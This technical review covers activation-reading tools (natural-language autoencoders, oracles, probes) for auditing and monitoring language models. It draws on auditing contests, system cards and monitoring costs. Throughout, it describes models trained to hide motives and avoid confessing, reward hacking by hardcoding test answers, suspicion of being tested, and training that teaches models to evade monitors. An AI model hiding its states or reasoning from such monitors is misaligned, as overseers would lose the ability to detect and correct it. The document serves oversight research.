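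The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier research on this model. It won if its report established that the target knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models, but not if the report only listed the habits.

Without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions labelled the habit as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that linked them, and they did not reliably help the agent win.

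The agent still did better with an NLA when it could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data. The pretraining data contained the invented study, and the agent often found it almost immediately. Agents limited to this data even did better than agents with all the data, because the latter mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be.

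The result is promising but narrow. Even with the NLA, the agent failed at least 85% of the time without training data, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The researchers also changed the marking rules from an earlier version of the contest to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

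The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. Some of the revealing descriptions may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. An auditor would benefit either way, but the contest does not show which source produced the descriptions. Running the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to distinguish the two sources.

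### Which tools help an auditing agent

One target model is too few to rank auditing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets from Llama-3.3-70B for *AuditBench*. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme. The targets cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. Both methods rewarded discreet answers, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

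An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target, and most sets included one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automatic text completion | 58.0% |
| Automatic writing of user messages | 53.2% |
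| Automatic prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read activations. Text completion has the target continue a passage outside the chat format, another method has it write the user's side of a conversation, and prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. In the automatic versions, another model writes many varied inputs and collects the target's responses. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the three methods did no better than chat alone.

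The five tools that use activations were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference on targets that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on targets with the stricter training.

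Oracles were among the better activation tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. In one group of targets that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with automatic prefilling, a much simpler method.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could give useful evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes misleading output drew it away from productive questions. In other cases, it had the right evidence but could not form the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. This resembles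 the null result with CHIVE, where readings included the cause and the behaviour without connecting them.

*AuditBench* came out in February 2026, before NLAs and before Bauer and colleagues' improved oracles, so it does not show how well the newest readers would do. Its results are still compatible with the contest's. *AuditBench* scores are based on finding a behaviour, and the NLA did not significantly help with that in the contest either. The NLA helped the agent identify the motive behind behaviours it could already find by chatting.

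### How the target learned its secret

How well a reader does on a model organism can depend on how researchers created it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They taught each quirk to small models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

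An activation oracle received the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, on prompts unrelated to the quirk. Another language model then guessed the quirk from the oracle's answers. Success varied widely between training methods, and a method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find.

The researchers also trained new models to imitate the replies of a model that already had a quirk, so that they learned the quirk too. The average success rate at finding the quirk was 16.3% for these imitators, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training often uses text written in an unnatural style, which leaves traces that make the quirk easier to find. Imitators learn from ordinary replies that happen to contain the quirk.

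Success was also low, at 10.8%, when they built the quirk into the preference data used in the original model's training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted habit would arise by accident. Mixing in unrelated training text did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four.

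These models had only about 1 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include NLAs. The objection still applies to the earlier results. The secrets in the original oracle tests came from narrow fine-tuning. The target in Anthropic's contest learned its motive from invented documents, and training on such documents produced the easiest targets in *AuditBench*. Success on such models does not show how often a reader would find a motive that developed during normal training. The strongest results also usually required a comparison with the original model, and a developer auditing a new model may have no suitable original.

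### A model that marks its own suspicions

Measurements of test awareness in Claude cannot be checked against known answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, published in November 2026, describes a way to supply such answers. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its reply whenever it thought it was being tested, and to mention neither the test nor the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in nearly all replies to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in about 15% of replies to real user conversations. When the system prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts.

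The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used linear probes, the J-lens and activation oracles, all built for the original Qwen model, which had not learned what the symbol meant. For the best version of each method, the median AUC across four sets of prompts was 0.661 for the probes, 0.717 for the J-lens and 0.632 for the oracle, where 0.5 is chance. On one of the sets, no method did clearly better than chance.

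Even these scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers waited until they had seen the results to choose the best of ten probes, the best of 22 ways of scoring the J-lens and the best of 18 ways of scoring the oracle. An auditor who did not know the symbol could not make those choices.

However, the symbol covers only part of what auditors care about, because it mostly appears when a question looks like an exam. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it appeared in just 5% of replies when the prompt did not announce an evaluation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about suspicion in the blackmail test, where the model may doubt that the whole situation is real. It also did not test NLAs, so their accuracy on this model is unknown.

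### Readers in system cards

Anthropic was already using activations in its safety tests in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found features for fake or suspicious content grew stronger during the model's training. Suppressing such features made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often and, in some cases, behave worse. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

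By April 2026, the audit of Mythos Preview included a verbalizer made from an earlier version of the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the system card, explains that Anthropic treated a concept as well supported if the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned it consistently across tokens. This helps filter out invented details, although mentions at neighbouring tokens are not independent evidence. A companion summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests showed internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

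Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes its analysis of activations in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, where the readings help show how far the other tests can be trusted. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less dependable check.

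For the Mythos 5.2 card, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link an internal state to a concrete choice by the model. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview or with the NLA rates for Opus 4.6, because the methods differ.

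Other developers' published figures may measure something different. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites system cards, including one from OpenAI, that report how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. This rate can be measured without a reader, but it misses any suspicion of being tested that the model does not write down.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the outside critic cheema argues that the most important question is how much the model's behaviour changed when it suspected a test, and in which direction. The scores in the Mythos 5.2 card suggest that this suspicion affected the model's choices in many transcripts, but the card gives little or no estimate of the change. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026),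 Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. One way to estimate the effect would be to suppress the relevant features and rerun the tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

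## Running readers while the model works

Auditors usually work from stored transcripts, so they can wait minutes for a reading. A reader that monitors a live model has to keep up with it, and every reply requires additional computation.

### What full coverage would cost

A target model with 36 layers and 8 billion parameters, about the size of Qwen3-8B, computes 36,000 activations while writing a 1,000-token reply, one for each layer at each token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every activation would take 18 million tokens. Describing the activations from only one layer would take 500,000.

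A reader can cover the reply with much less compute if it takes activations from many layers at once and averages them over windows of 64 tokens, as Bazzani and Mossing tried. The reply contains 16 windows, counting the incomplete last one, so descriptions of 150 tokens each total 2,400 tokens.

To compare these options with a probe, it helps to count arithmetic operations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, use two estimates:

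operations per token for a language model ≈ 2N

operations per token for a linear probe on every layer ≈ 2Ld

The target has N = 8 billion parameters and needs 2N = 16 billion operations per token. The probe needs 2Ld operations per token, where L = 36 is the number of layers and d is the number of values in each activation. If d is 4,096, a plausible size for such a model, the probe needs about 295,000 operations.

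| What runs beside the target | Tokens the reader writes | Arithmetic compared with the target's own |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe on every layer, at every token | None | 0.002% |
| One 150-token reading of many layers per 64-token window | 2,400 | 2.4 times |
| A 500-token reading at every token of one layer | 500,000 | 500 times |
| A 500-token reading at every token of every layer | 18 million | 18,000 times |

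The figures in the table are for a reader as large as the target, and they count only the tokens that the two models write. They leave out the reader's fixed prompt and the user's prompt, which a monitor may also need to cover. Bazzani and Mossing's 150 tokens per description is an upper limit, and the open NLAs that Torrielli and colleagues ran wrote only about 130 tokens per activation. At that length, full coverage would take 4.7 million tokens instead of 18 million, which is still far too many.

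Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of even a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also rule out reading every token a target produces during reinforcement learning, although they think probes or sparse autoencoders might work for this.

Training the reader is a smaller obstacle because it happens only once. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,700. This figure excludes the warm start and covers a reader for one layer.

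### Cheap checks first

These constraints suggest monitoring in stages. Probes run on every layer and token, a language-model reader runs only where a probe flags something, and a person or a stronger model examines whatever still looks suspicious. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a 2025 paper, claims to be the first to pass cases from activation probes to a language-model monitor.

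With two automatic steps, the average cost per reply is

cost = first check + share escalated × second check

The choice of first check has a large effect on total compute. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, a small language model checked the text of every conversation and passed about 10% to a second model three times its size. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the average is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small model with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed 5.5% of traffic to the second model. The average falls to about 0.055 units, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

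The same calculation applies to readers. If probes flagged 5.5% of replies and a reader described every window of those replies, the extra computation would average 0.055 × 2.4, or about 13% of the target's own. Describing only one flagged window per reply would bring it below 1%. With so little extra computation, a developer could run the reader several times on the same window and keep the claims that are consistent across runs.

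### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published accounts of such probes in January 2026. In both systems, the second check is done by a language model that reads text rather than activations, so using an activation reader for that check remains a proposal.

Anthropic's probe is meant to detect assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reads activations from every layer of the target, and versions that used fewer layers missed more harmful exchanges on a fixed test set. The probe must score the exchange after each token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless passage, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score there too.

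Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens and giving high averages more weight in the loss:

weight of token t = exp(sₜ) / sum of exp(s) over all tokens

Here sₜ is the averaged score at token t. If the score is −3 in a harmless opening and 3 in a later harmful passage, the two weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. The opening has almost no effect on training, even though the whole exchange is labelled harmful. In an exchange labelled harmless, the same rule puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm.

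In live use, the system keeps a running average, because it then needs to store only one number between tokens:

running score = a · new score + (1 − a) · previous running score

With a = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, a single score of 8 raises the running score to 4, and a following 0 lowers it to 2. Three scores of 8 in a row raise it from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7. An alarm set at 5 would go off during the run of high scores but not after the single one.

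If the probe raises an alarm, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Keeping the probe's score helps because the two make fairly different mistakes. On test data, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two text classifiers did.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real conversations without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation required when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The first generation added 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

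The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries flagged, while the summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. If nearly all queries are harmless, the difference is small. Neither figure shows how many harmful replies the system missed, because nobody has labelled all the live traffic.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, reports both kinds of error, but only on test sets. The team trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares two probes with Gemini models that read the prompt as text.

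| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |

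The simple probe missed almost every harmful request in a long prompt because it relied on the mean score. The ordinary long prompts around these requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a short request hardly changed the mean. Using the highest score at any single token avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has many tokens that could each cause a false alarm, and one probe of this kind wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The chosen probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, as a compromise between the two methods.

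The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Flash using two thresholds. The system used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the prompts in between to Flash. This gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending too many prompts to Flash made the results worse again. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large, so the exact ranking of the methods may not be reliable.

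These results informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, though the paper gives no error rates from live use. Probes were still part of Google's safeguards in October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reports that the model's safety documentation lists "introspection probes" alongside text classifiers and monitors of written reasoning.

Developers who need more than a linear probe can use a monitor that is still smaller than a full-sized reader. In earlier work on reusing the target's own computation, Anthropic tested a monitor that adds only one layer's worth of arithmetic, which is about 3% of the total in a 36-layer model. It detected harmful content slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% overhead.

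### What each step can miss

Missed cases accumulate across the steps, because each check sees only what the previous one flagged. Suppose that 100 replies in a million involve a hidden problem, and the probes flag 55,000 replies, including 90 of those 100. The reader confirms 80% of those 90 and wrongly confirms 1% of the other flagged replies, which is about the rate at which Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions of honest transcripts suggested fabrication. A person then receives about 620 cases, of which 72 are real. If the person recognises 90% of those 72, the system has caught 65 of the original 100.

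The most serious gap is at the first step, because a probe can raise an alarm only about a property that someone thought to name. A system that runs the reader only after an alarm therefore loses much of the reader's ability to find the unexpected. Developers can recover some of that ability by also sending the reader a random sample of replies. Reading every window in 1% of replies would add about 2.4% to the target's arithmetic. A sample that small could reveal a common behavior but would usually miss a rare event.

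The reader may miss a real problem because it reads the wrong layer, or because averaging over a window has weakened a concept present at only one token. It may also report a problem that doesn't exist, or give a false innocent explanation for a real one. Developers should therefore not let a reassuring description override a probe's alarm without other evidence. Anthropic's design keeps the probe's score in the final decision so that it doesn't rely on one tool.

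The last check can fail if the reader's description influences the reviewer too much. In the CHIVE experiment, access to NLA descriptions changed some of Claude Opus 4.8's answers without improving its accuracy overall. A reviewer could reduce this risk by judging the transcript before reading the description. For harmful content visible in the conversation, a strong text classifier is probably the better second step, leaving the activation reader for states that the text may not show.

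### Capturing activations from a running model

Software for serving language models normally discards activations after using them, so a monitor needs extra code to save them. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes NNsight, a programming library that researchers can use for this. The researcher writes ordinary code that refers to values inside the model and marks the ones to save. NNsight turns this code into a graph of extra operations, inserts them among the model's own, and returns the marked values at the end. The same graph can run on a local machine or on NDIF, a shared service that keeps large open models loaded for researchers.

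Commercial services have a further problem because they process many users' requests at once. vLLM, a widely used serving program, combines tokens from different requests into one batch. The plugin vLLM-Lens uses vLLM's records of where each request begins and ends to pick out the right vectors. It copies them from the GPU to main memory, compresses them without loss, and returns them when the reply is complete. When the plugin's developers tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's activations for every token slowed generation by about 20%.

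Returning activations after the reply suits research, but a live reader needs them while the target model is still generating its reply. This is easier for a probe, because it can run on the GPU that already holds the activation and send out only a score.

Saved activations also take up a lot of space. If each of the 4,096 values occupies two bytes, one activation takes about 8 kilobytes. The 1,000-token reply then needs about 8 megabytes for one layer and 295 megabytes for all 36, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. A million such replies would fill 295 terabytes before compression.

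A service could instead hold activations briefly and save only the windows that a probe flags. One 64-token window across all layers takes up about 19 megabytes, so 55,000 flagged windows would need about 1 terabyte. The service could also save just the text and rerun the target on it when someone wants a reading. That needs almost no storage, but the new activations may differ slightly from the originals because of rounding differences like those Geiping found.

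More hardware does not remove the delay. Suppose the target and the reader each generate 100 tokens per second. A 64-token window takes 0.64 seconds to fill, and a 150-token description of it takes another 1.5 seconds. By the time the description is complete, the target has generated 150 more tokens. Running readings in parallel lets the system cover more windows, but no single description finishes sooner.

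The service can hold back text until the reader has finished, which makes users wait, or it can show text immediately, in which case the reader can stop only what comes later. Holding back text only after a probe raises an alarm would spare most users the wait. A two-second pause is worthwhile before an agent takes an action that it cannot undo, such as deleting files.

### Why readings make a poor training reward

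A developer whose reader finds signs of deception may want to use that information in training, for example by lowering the target's reward whenever a description mentions deception. The target could then earn a higher reward if it became less deceptive, or if its activations changed so that the reader no longer described the deception. The reward is the same in both cases, and the developer can no longer use the reader to tell them apart.

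The same problem arises with written reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing about a shortcut could learn to take it without mentioning it. Google says in its October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring the model's reasoning. In thezvi's view, practices like Google's do not seem to have weakened such monitoring much, though indirect pressure may be one reason it is getting harder.

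When a model's reward depends on what a monitor detects rather than on what the model does, training can make the monitor unreliable. This might happen faster or slower for readers of activations than for monitors of written reasoning, because activations differ from written reasoning. More generally, developers can train a target model in ways that defeat readers.

Dingeto's RECAP also trains the target through classifiers that read its activations. Such training is dangerous if it rewards the target when the monitor finds nothing, but RECAP rewards the target for making chosen facts easier to detect.

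Weaker forms of the same pressure are harder to avoid. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the most reassuring readings, the choice favours versions that the reader misreads as well as versions that behave better. The case of Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian suggests a safer use, since the readings led researchers to faulty training data. A developer can correct the data and then check the model's behaviour directly, without rewarding the model for a clean reading. Keeping one reader out of all training decisions would also leave an independent check for the final audit.
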